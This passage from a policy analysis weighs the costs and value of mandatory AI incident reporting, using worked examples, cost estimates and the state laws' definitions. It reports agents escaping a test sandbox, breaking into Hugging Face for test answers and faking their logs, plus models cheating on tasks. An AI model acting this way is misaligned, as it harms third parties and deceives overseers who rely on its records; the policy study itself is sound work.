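Without a report, ordering the fix costs $20 million for certain. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 5% of $200 million, or $10 million, so the regulator does nothing.

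Suppose the law requires one of the developers to check its model and report the result. The report has an 80% chance of flagging the flaw if the model has it, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't.

| What happens | Chance | Regulator's decision | Cost if it happens | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaw, report flags it | 4% | Orders the fix | $20 million | $0.8 million |
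| No flaw, false alarm | 9.5% | Orders the fix | $20 million | $1.9 million |
| Real flaw, report misses it | 1% | Does nothing | $200 million | $2 million |
| No flaw, no alarm | 85.5% | Does nothing | $0 | $0 |

The report cuts the expected cost from $10 million to $4.7 million, so it is worth $5.3 million. Only about 30% of alarms point to a real flaw, but the regulator should still act on every alarm, because a 30% chance of losing $200 million is an expected loss of about $60 million, and acting costs $20 million. A perfect report would cut the expected cost to $1 million and be worth $9 million, so improving the check is worth at most another $3.7 million.

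A report has no value if it cannot change the regulator's decision. If the fix cost $100 million, the regulator would not order it even after an alarm, because the expected loss from leaving the models alone would be only about $59 million. The regulator would also not act if the check raised an alarm half the time when there was no flaw. An alarm would then increase the chance of a real flaw to only about 8%, which is too low to justify spending $20 million. A report also has no value if nobody who reads it has the power to order a fix.

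A report is also worth less if it arrives late. Suppose it arrives after half of the $200 million has been lost. The fix can then save only $100 million, and the value of the report drops from $5.3 million to $1.3 million. A long filing deadline therefore costs users money even when the developer eventually reports everything.

Most of a report's value goes to people other than the developer that files it. If that developer would bear a tenth of the losses and pay for a tenth of the fix, its share of the benefit is $530,000, so it would refuse to spend $1 million on a report worth $5.3 million to everyone combined. If it had to pay for half of the fix, the report would raise its own expected cost from $1 million to $1.55 million, even before any lawsuit or bad publicity. Even a well-run company in this position won't report voluntarily.

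### Who could decide differently

The example has one user making one decision, but a real incident has many users and many decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and put the models in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on the models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the sandbox, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its part five days later.

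Arnold and Llerena list about a dozen questions that the public accounts left open. The answers would matter to different people for different reasons.

| User | What the user could decide | What the user would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Whether testing may resume, and on what conditions | How secure the sandbox was, how long detection took, what the developer has changed |
| Other developers | Whether to suspend similar tests of their own | How the agents got out, and whether there had been earlier warning signs |
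| Software makers and possible targets | Which flaw to repair first | Which flaw the agents exploited |
| Customers | Whether to give the model access to their systems | How the test version differed from the one on sale |
| Researchers | Which causes of such behaviour to study | The instructions and incentives in the test |
| Legislators and the public | Whether the law needs to change | How often such events happen and how much harm they do |

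California's short incident form would leave most of these questions unanswered. It could still be valuable as a starting point if the authority that receives it can ask for more information. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have investigative powers because an authority often won't know what information it needs until after a serious event.

A report's value to one user can overlap with its value to another, so the values can't always be added together. If the regulator's order would have prevented a loss anyway, a rival that makes the same repair a day later prevents almost no additional loss. But when users face separate decisions, one report can serve all of them, because copying it costs almost nothing. Arnold and Llerena are puzzled that some state laws restrict what an authority may pass on from developers' assessments of internal use, because the federal government is often best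 able to act on those assessments.

A report is also worth less when its readers already know its contents. Arnold and Llerena object that if developers have to report only massive damage or loss of life, governments will learn little they wouldn't have learned from the news. By the same logic, a report of an unpublicized near miss inside a company may be worth more to outsiders than a report of a widely covered disaster.

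Some evidence suggests that users act on shared reports. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which warns American organisations about hacking, cites research by the security firm Bitsight on how quickly organisations repair known software flaws. Rapid repair was about 4.7 times as likely after a CISA alert, while sustained social media coverage was associated with a 2.7-fold increase. The comparison probably overstates the alerts' effect somewhat, because CISA tends to issue them about flaws that organisations would have hurried to repair anyway.

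### When investors are the users

American securities law is an example of a reporting duty based on the value of information to only one group, investors. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They must disclose harm to anyone else only if it could cost the company money through a lawsuit, a fine or lost sales.

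Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) tested how much AI harm such a rule reveals. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 registered companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. They used language models, checked against human coders, to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed both before and after the incident, so the researchers could see whether it had ever warned investors about that type of risk.

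For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed the relevant type of risk either before the event or in its next filing. Companies had disclosed it for 67% of system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of "social system harms", meaning disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information that a society relies on, and concentration of power. For example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of toxic output in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search engine cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a kind of risk that Alphabet had not mentioned in any filing.

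Among the 13 companies that had both types of incident, the gap in earlier disclosure was still 52 percentage points, so a few unusual companies don't explain the pattern. It has also persisted as companies have written more about AI. The share of all incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since then.

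The same explanation fits fraud. When criminals used AI systems to run scams, the victims lost money but the company that supplied the system usually didn't, and companies had disclosed the relevant risk in only 58% of cases. Company size also seems to affect disclosure. Amazon had a relevant warning in force before only 8 of 150 incidents in which its AI systems injured workers or failed customers, and Apple before only 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that investors judge a risk against the whole company, so a single incident at a very large company is not material. If so, a reporting test based on what is material to investors would require the least from very large companies, even though their products reach the most people.

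These figures make disclosure look better than it is, because a vague sentence about AI written years before an incident can count as disclosing the risk. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. But the share with no matching disclosure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. It falls from 50% to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. The databases rely on the press, which covers large companies in English-speaking countries more heavily. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so some companies may have left out harms that investors would have wanted to know about.

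British evidence supports the same conclusion. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports by companies listed in the United Kingdom. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so in a way the researchers classed as substantive, with a specific mechanism and concrete measures against it. Only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed an actual harm from AI. Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, so many may have had little to disclose.

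This confirms that any cost constraint for AI needs to count the public's benefits, though it doesn't count against securities law as a service to investors. Disclosure to investors can still protect other people when their injuries are visible and expensive. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study which found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

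### What incident reporting costs

Producing an incident report takes several steps. The developer has to run monitors, pay people to look at the alerts, and keep logs, which can be very large for AI agents that work around the clock. When something looks wrong, engineers have to find out what happened, and lawyers then have to decide whether the law covers it and what the company can safely say. Then someone has to fill in the form, and someone in government has to read it.

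The most detailed official estimate for such a duty comes from the rule CISA proposed in April 2024 under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which included a full cost analysis. The Act will require companies in fields such as energy, health care and finance to report serious hacking incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The rule is not yet in force. CISA sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. CISA has said it is considering requests to lighten the burden, so the final estimates may differ from those in the proposal.

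CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, of which industry would pay $1,444.5 million and the government $1,175.3 million. It assumed that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and that 5% of them would have a reportable incident each year. Its central estimate was 210,525 reports by 2033, including updates, with a range of about 84,000 to 464,000.

| Activity | Estimated cost | Main assumptions |
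|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | $1,055.5 million | 13 hours for each covered organisation, about 17 minutes for each of 12.9 million others, and half an hour a year afterwards |
| Keeping records | $306.1 million | Four terabytes of data per incident, stored for two years longer than usual |
| Filing | $79.1 million | 3 hours for a first report, 7.5 hours for an update |
| Help-desk calls and enforcement | $3.8 million | One ten-minute call per report, 100 official requests for information a year |
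| Government staff and technology | $1,175.3 million | About $116 million a year from 2025 |

Filing reports makes up about 5% of the industry's costs. At CISA's assumed wage of $86.29 an hour, a first report costs about $260 in staff time, while storing the data from the incident costs about $2,200. The largest cost is reading the rule, including $432 million for businesses that would read just enough to learn that it doesn't apply to them. An AI law with a clear size limit would avoid nearly all of this cost. If 15 frontier developers each spent 13 hours reading the law, at the same cost per company, the total would be about $24,000.

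The government's share is about $5,600 per report, roughly 15 times what the average report costs to file. CISA notes that much of this pays for systems and staff it would need however many organisations the rule covered. An AI authority would spread such costs over fewer reports. If a ten-person office cost $2 million a year and received 20 reports, it would spend $100,000 on each. That may be money well spent, but a legislature that counts only developers' costs will leave it out of the comparison.

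CISA's table has no entry for detecting or investigating attacks. The three hours for a first report cover filling in the form and gathering the facts for it, and CISA does not price legal review of individual reports separately. Leaving out detection and investigation is reasonable if companies would do that work anyway, as a hacked bank surely would. That assumption is less safe for AI, because a developer has strong reasons of its own to investigate the theft of its model but weaker ones to find out why an agent behaved deceptively in a task it completed successfully.

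Legal costs depend partly on what the authority may do with a report. CISA's proposal lets companies keep their legal privileges over the information they file, bars regulators from acting against a company on the basis of its report alone, and keeps the report out of court. A company that ignores the duty to report until CISA issues a subpoena loses those protections. Lawyers should need less time to review a report that cannot be used against their client. But people harmed by an incident cannot use the report when they sue.

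The US government has also estimated how much work a reporting duty would create for AI developers in particular. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) requiring companies to notify it each quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or owned a very large computing cluster. The department would then send each company questions about its security, the ownership of its models' weights and the results of its safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and estimated that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year complying.

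Split among 15 companies, the 5,000 hours come to about 333 each, or two months of one employee's time. Even at $500 an hour, the whole industry would have paid $2.5 million a year, less than the $3 million assumed earlier for a single virus study. The department did not explain how it reached 5,000 hours, so the figure is only a rough guide. It also covers only handing over test results, not running the tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the government has since rescinded the executive order that the proposal carried out.

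### The extra cost of filing

These estimates suggest that reporting is cheap once the information exists. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test environment, and the developer spends $400,000 investigating because it wants to prevent a repeat. Filling in the form then adds a few hundred dollars. If outside lawyers spend 40 hours on the report at $1,000 an hour, they add $40,000, a tenth of what the developer has already spent. The investigation is not a cost of reporting, just as a virus study that the developer's own staff want is not. Arnold and Llerena apply the same reasoning to governments, arguing that an authority that already holds the information can pass it to others who need it at little extra cost, provided the recipients keep it confidential.

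A cost exemption therefore makes more sense for gathering information than for filing it, although having to file quickly can be a greater burden than the hours alone suggest. During an incident, the engineers who could write the report are also trying to stop the damage. The state laws ease this problem by allowing reports in stages, and Arnold and Llerena would add periodic reports for matters that don't need an urgent response. CISA estimates 3 hours for a first report and 7.5 for an update, which suggests that the later stage takes more work.

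If developers had to report only information they already have, they would still have a reason not to look for more. To counter that, Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies report in anonymous or combined form so that those that look hardest don't suffer for it.

### Rare catastrophes

The worked example assumed that everyone accepted the 5% chance of a flaw, but no such agreement exists for the gravest AI risks. Bommasani and colleagues, whom California's governor asked for advice before the state passed its law, write that powerful AI could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, and that "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks." The value of a report can depend almost entirely on that probability. If everything else in the invented example stays the same, the report's value varies with the probability as follows.

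| Chance of a flaw before the report | Best decision without the report | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do nothing | $0 |
| 5% | Do nothing | $5.3 million |
| 10% | Either, at equal cost | $12.6 million |
| 20% | Order the fix | $7.2 million |
| 40% | Order the fix | $0 |

The report is worth most to a regulator who is undecided about ordering a fix. A regulator who puts the chance of a problem at 1% would dismiss an alarm as probably false, and one who puts it at 40% would order the fix even if the report found nothing. The report is useless to both because it wouldn't change their decisions, but a regulator somewhere between them would pay millions for it.

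When an agency can't estimate a rule's benefit, it can calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. White House guidance to agencies recommends this method, called break-even analysis, for such cases. CISA considered it for CIRCIA because it had put no money value on the rule's benefits, but did not complete the calculation. Its figures allow a rough estimate. The rule would cost about $245 million a year, and CISA suggests that a serious incident might cost its victim $52 million, so preventing five a year would cover the cost. But CISA also reports that the typical loss in a set of 1,893 recorded cyber incidents was $266,000. On that figure, the rule would have to prevent about 920 incidents a year, or 6% of the roughly 15,800 that CISA expects organisations to report. Experts can debate either estimate, and CISA will be able to check its assumptions as reports arrive.

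Break-even analysis helps less for a catastrophe with no precedent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI reporting regime costs $50 million a year and the disaster it might prevent would cost $100 billion. The regime pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 0.05 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% a year needs reporting to remove only a twentieth of the risk, which sounds achievable, but someone who thinks it is 0.01% will reject the regime even if it would eliminate the risk entirely.

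Developers can fairly object that this method will justify any reporting duty, since the duty's supporters can always imagine a bigger disaster. Supporters should therefore have to explain how a report would lower the risk. They should state who would read it, what that person could order, and how often similar reports have led to a repair. Those claims can be checked much sooner than a forecast of catastrophe.

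Estimates of the probability of a disaster should also change as reports come in. If developers had to report every escape from a test environment, 40 escapes in a year should leave people less confident in companies' control of their models than none would. Escapes are only one step on the way to a disaster, so the count would not settle how likely a disaster is, but it would be better evidence than anyone outside the companies has now. A legislature that rejects reporting because it thinks the risk is small loses a good way to check whether it is right.

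## Where to set the line for reporting an incident

A developer usually has to decide whether to report an event before anyone understands it. A reporting threshold therefore has to depend on how likely people are to learn something from the event, as well as on how much harm it did.

### A formula for the threshold

Some events hold a usable lesson, meaning that somebody who reads about them will have good reason to repair a flaw, stop a test or change a rule. Let q be the chance that an event holds such a lesson, and V the lesson's value to everyone who could use it. Let c be what the report costs the developer, and r what it costs the authority that reads it. On average the report is worth q × V and costs c + r, so the developer should report when

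q × V > c + r

Dividing by V shows that a report is worth filing when q is at least (c + r) ÷ V. Suppose a lesson is worth $5 million (V), and a full report costs the developer $50,000 (c) and the reader $10,000 (r). The line is then $60,000 ÷ $5 million, or 1.2%, so a developer should report an event even if it sees only a 2% chance that anyone will learn from it.

The more a lesson might be worth, the lower the line for a full report. The line falls to 0.12% if the lesson might be worth $50 million, as it could be for a weakness in the safeguards against biological misuse, and rises to 12% if the lesson is worth only $500,000.

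The cost c should include only the work that the reporting rule adds. But a rule that demands a complete account of every event may force a developer to run investigations it would otherwise skip. If each investigation costs $400,000, the total cost of a report rises to $460,000 and the line rises to 9.2%, so a legislature that requires complete accounts will have to accept far fewer reports.

The formula includes only the value of the lessons learned from a report. Reporting also gives managers a reason to prevent incidents, so the line should be lower, and people injured in an incident are entitled to hear about it whatever q is. Developers should not make the calculation for each event, because a company that would rather stay silent will tend to find that q is small. A legislature can instead estimate q for whole types of event and write into the law which types must be reported.

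### A short notice first

A cheaper report justifies a lower line. If a notice of a few sentences costs the developer and the authority a total of $3,000, the line at the same value of $5 million is 0.06%, or about one event in 1,700.

That figure assumes that the authority can learn the lesson from the notice alone, which will rarely be true. More often the notice will lead the authority to ask for a full report, and sometimes the authority will fail to see that an event matters. Suppose it asks for a full report on one notice in 20 and finds half of the lessons this way. The average cost per event is then $6,000 and the average benefit is q × $2.5 million, so the line is at q = 0.24%.

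| Rule | Average cost per event | Share of lessons found | Line for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report on every event | $60,000 | All | 1.2% |
| Short notice that conveys the lesson by itself | $3,000 | All | 0.06% |
| Short notice, then a full report on one event in 20 | $6,000 | Half | 0.24% |

If 400 events occur a year and each has a 0.5% chance of holding a lesson, they hold two lessons on average, worth $10 million in total. Full reports on all of them would cost $24 million, so a legislature that could only choose between requiring full reports and requiring nothing would require nothing. Notices on all 400 events and full reports on 20 of them would cost $2.4 million and yield one lesson, worth $5 million.

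The gain depends on the authority picking the right 20. If it picked them at random, it would find a lesson in only about one year out of ten and lose money. The notice therefore has to contain facts that help the authority choose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks a mandatory report should cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. It also wants an independent agency to uncover facts that were not apparent when the developer filed.

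When writing a full report at once would get in the way of stopping the harm, Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first, then a thorough report once the event is over or officials ask for it. They also think that a light reporting duty can cover a wide range of events, and that lawmakers should require more burdensome disclosures only for narrow categories. The state laws ask for little more than a date and a short summary, which is roughly the $3,000 notice, but they set the line higher than would make sense even for the $60,000 report.

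### When more reports carry less information

The formula also assumes that one report does not reduce the value of the next. This is false when an authority receives more reports than it can read properly. US banks must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, when they suspect a customer of laundering money. They filed about 840,000 reports in 2014 and more than 1.1 million in 2019, according to Gao et al. (2022).

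In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) modelled how such a system can fail even when every bank is honest. The model has five assumptions.

1. Reports are brief, so a bank cannot pass on everything it knows about a transaction.
2. The state fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that later proves criminal, but never for reporting an innocent one.
3. The bank is never certain whether a transaction is criminal.
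4. The bank has to pay for monitoring before it has anything to report.
5. Nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the bank knew when it made its decision.

When a transaction looks harmless, a bank compares the cost of filing a report with the expected fine for not filing. The expected fine is the chance that the transaction is criminal, times the chance that the state finds out, times the size of the fine. If the state sets the fine high enough, filing is cheaper for every transaction. The reports then don't help the state identify suspicious transactions, and it catches no more launderers than it would without reports.

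The same arithmetic works for an AI developer. Suppose its models produce 1,000 odd events a year, of which ten are dangerous, and its staff judge nine events in ten correctly. They will flag 108 events as worrying, nine of them dangerous, and set aside 892, of which one is dangerous. Suppose also that monitoring costs $1,000 an event, a notice costs the developer $3,000, and the state eventually discovers half of the unreported dangerous events.

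| Fine for an unreported dangerous event | What the developer does | Notices | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $0.3 million | Does not monitor | 0 | – |
| $0.3 million to $5.4 million | Monitors, and reports what looks worrying | 108 | 1 in 12 |
| Above about $5.4 million | Reports everything | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

California's maximum penalty is $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), and New York's is $3 million for a repeat violation. Both fall in the middle range here. But if the state discovered every unreported event instead of half, that range's upper limit would drop to about $2.7 million, and New York's $3 million penalty would be enough to make the developer report everything.

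This creates a difficulty for two-stage reporting. Short notices let an authority hear about more events, but their low cost also makes it easier for a company worried about fines to send too many. If a report cost the developer $50,000 instead of $3,000, the fine would have to exceed $89 million before the developer would benefit from reporting everything. Takáts expected technology to lower the cost of reporting in banking and recommended charging banks a fee for each report, to reflect the attention it takes away from the others. The paper's other remedies are lower fines and a "safe harbor", a period in which banks with a good reporting record face no fines.

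The evidence for the model is suggestive. FinCEN's fines for neglecting reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Yearly filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks seemed to be filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But the same pattern would have appeared if prosecutors had turned to other crimes, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered. Italian data provide some evidence against the model. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not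 limited to low-quality ones.

AI developers are less likely than banks to over-report, because they report on themselves rather than on their customers. A bank loses little by filing a report, but each report a developer files may bring it bad publicity or a lawsuit. The developer's private cost of filing is therefore already far above $3,000, and charging it a fee as well would be a mistake.

Two of the five assumptions are also easier to avoid. There are perhaps 15 frontier developers, so an authority can telephone one that files a puzzling notice, and reports therefore need not be brief. If the developer keeps its AI system's logs, the authority can also use them later to check what the developer could have known. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy research organisation, recommends specifying which data developers must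 preserve.

The danger would return if developers let their own models write the notices, since filing a thousand would then take almost no effort. An authority could guard against this by making developers rank their notices by importance. It could then read the top-ranked notices first and hold a company to account if it had ranked a disaster far down the list.

### Harm, capability, novelty and safeguard failure

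Nobody can observe q directly, so a law has to use an observable proxy. The main candidates are the harm an event caused, the capability it revealed, how new it was, and whether a safeguard failed.

| Line drawn by | What triggers a report | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death, injury or financial loss above a set amount | Outsiders can check it | The report comes after the damage |
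| Capability | A model does something dangerous that earlier models could not | Catches risks with high stakes before anyone is hurt | Somebody has to test for it, and the line goes out of date |
| Novelty | An event unlike any already known | Closest to the chance of a lesson | A developer does not know what others have seen |
| Safeguard failure | A control that should have held did not | Visible in logs, with no need to prove intent | Companies with few controls record few failures |

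Harm is the easiest criterion to verify and the least related to q. Engineers may learn nothing from a death caused by a well-understood fault. But if a model escapes its test environment without hurting anyone, they may learn that a whole class of test environments is unsafe. Any reporting law should still include harm as a criterion, for the sake of the victims.

Capability is a good guide to V, since a lesson about biological or cyber abilities could prevent very large losses. But models improve so quickly that almost every release can do something dangerous that its predecessor could not. A fixed list of abilities would soon either cover every release or miss the abilities that matter.

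Novelty would be the ideal threshold for reporting an incident if anyone could apply it. An authority could publish a list of the event types it already understands and treat everything else as new. A developer would then only have to check whether an event's type is on the list.

A safeguard failure is a practical sign that there is something to learn from an incident, because it shows the developer that a control it relied on did not work. An engineer can establish in minutes that an agent reached a system it had no permission to use, but people can argue for months over whether the agent "deceived" anyone or the company "lost control" of it. Arnold and Llerena think loss of control or deception should be enough to trigger a report, but not necessary. They would instead base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, and they suggest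 unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in high-risk fields, and failures of safety or security.

A list of safeguard failures is probably the best of these lines for requiring a short notice, since it leaves the least to the judgment of a developer that would rather not file. The rules must also require a minimum set of safeguards, or the most careless developers will have the fewest failures to report because they have few safeguards that can fail. Harm, or a request from the authority, can then trigger the full report.

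### The four categories in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues quote the California text, which covers four things:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or taking them, where this results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
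3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The categories for weights, catastrophe and loss of control all require actual harm. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under any of them. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the reporting system is meant to ensure that the state tracks "severe or high-risk events", but only the deception category covers a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. Before New York's legislature adopted California's wording, it had tied its definition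 to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models under internal evaluation tested these categories. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so OpenAI had to report the breach only if the deception category applied. Arnold and Llerena examined each of that category's conditions shortly afterward.

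In July, it was unclear whether the models had used deception. They might simply have tried every available means of completing the task, and no public account showed them hiding what they did. But in late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

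Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not deception. They found the requirement that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy. An intrusion that hurt nobody is several steps away from one that kills 50 people, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases catastrophic risk a little.

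The duty to report applies only if all three conditions hold. A company lawyer who judged them 80%, 80% and 30% likely, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of a duty to report at 19%. The conditions also require the developer to know things that only an investigation could reveal, even though the purpose of reporting is to produce that knowledge.

On 10 August, before the evidence about the faked logs came out, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state Assembly hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reading of the text, and an agency has some reason not to stretch a law that carries penalties. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the Assembly committee, drew a more worrying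 conclusion at the hearing, that nobody could tell whether any company was complying with the law.

By the formula, the breach was far above any sensible reporting threshold. The companies best placed to learn from OpenAI's disclosure of it did so within weeks. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that other developers, including Anthropic and Meta, went looking and quickly found incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

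OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI, but that does not prove EU law required it to. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from voluntary disclosure, which has left gaps. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let the outside investigators examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had handled the problem. A regulator deciding whether tests could resume would want to know both. This is a good reason to let the authority, rather than the developer, decide what a full report covers.

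### The California lawsuit and the count of incidents

Officials tried other ways to get information. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Members of Congress asked for records, with little success.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state accused OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The suit did not rely on the duty to report incidents. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*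 that the state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how the company works.

The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The number did not come from a report required by law. The state said it was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta also said that OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of these cases.

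OpenAI replied that it had cooperated with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. It has called the July breach a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

At the invented prices, short notices for the 80 events counted would have cost $240,000, and full reports would have cost $4.8 million. Even requiring full reports would therefore have paid for itself if one of the events held a lesson worth $5 million. The breach at Hugging Face alone probably held one worth more than that.

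In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It called for a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they might get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

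This would draw the line by safeguard failure, and it would cover events like the July breach. But it concerns only other people's safeguards, so it would not cover an agent that switched off its own developer's monitoring and went no further, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections to keep models from getting round internal controls. A duty to monitor also does not oblige a developer to tell anyone what it finds. In September OpenAI published a framework for its own disclosures, which Reuters quotes as favouring openness "even when significance is uncertain". That is close to the reasoning behind a low value of q, but the policy is voluntary and OpenAI can withdraw it at any time.

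No amendment to the definition of a critical safety incident had passed by early December 2026. California's lawmakers ended their session within two weeks of OpenAI's request (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026, *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed*). At the end of October, they questioned AI executives in a committee hearing and were still calling for new safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The recommendations that followed in November, including wider incident reporting, would need a bill to become law.

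### The case for reporting near misses

Most of the 80 events were probably near misses, at least by the standard of the state laws, which is deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Several research groups want the laws to cover such events. GovAI recommends adding near misses to the mandatory regimes, together with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the most serious kinds, such as the theft of a model, even when no harm follows. Sidhu and colleagues note that CSET's proposal counts near misses as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes them in its definition.

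The main argument for reporting near misses is that they often have the same causes as disasters, and only luck separates the two. If a firewall stops an agent on Monday but is misconfigured by Tuesday, people could have learned the lesson from Monday's near miss, when nobody was hurt.

Near misses are also more frequent than injuries, so an authority can learn more from counting them. Suppose a developer has 80 escapes a year and each has a 1% chance of injuring somebody. If only injuries must be reported, there is a 45% chance that the authority receives no reports in a given year, and it will learn almost nothing from their absence. If every escape must be reported, it receives 80 reports and can see whether the number falls after a repair. Insurers could use the same counts to price their policies, a use that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists.

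Mission Local reports that in September 2026 Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that May. Under a duty to report any unauthorised access, an authority could have received notice of the hijacking weeks before the breach at Hugging Face. The duty could have prevented the breach only if the company had recognised what had happened and somebody with the power to halt the tests had read and understood the notice.

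### The case against, and some replies

Opponents worry first about the number of reports. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitors already produce so many alerts that sorting them seriously burdens developers. METR found earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt counted as a near miss, the total could run to many thousands, and the authority would have the same problem as FinCEN with its million reports.

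Reporting rules should cover only events in which a model crossed a defined boundary, and should require a short notice first. The volume of notices then looks manageable. If 15 developers each had 80 events a year and each notice took two hours to read, the reading would take 2,400 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Even if there were five times as many events, the cost would be six or seven salaries.

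A second complaint is vagueness. Almost anything could have caused serious harm if enough other things had gone wrong, and a company facing penalties deserves to know in advance what it must report. Sidhu and colleagues say the field has yet to settle what separates a near miss from an incident, or whether repeated failures count once or many times. The second question matters because the figure of 80 could describe 80 separate flaws or one flaw that nobody repaired.

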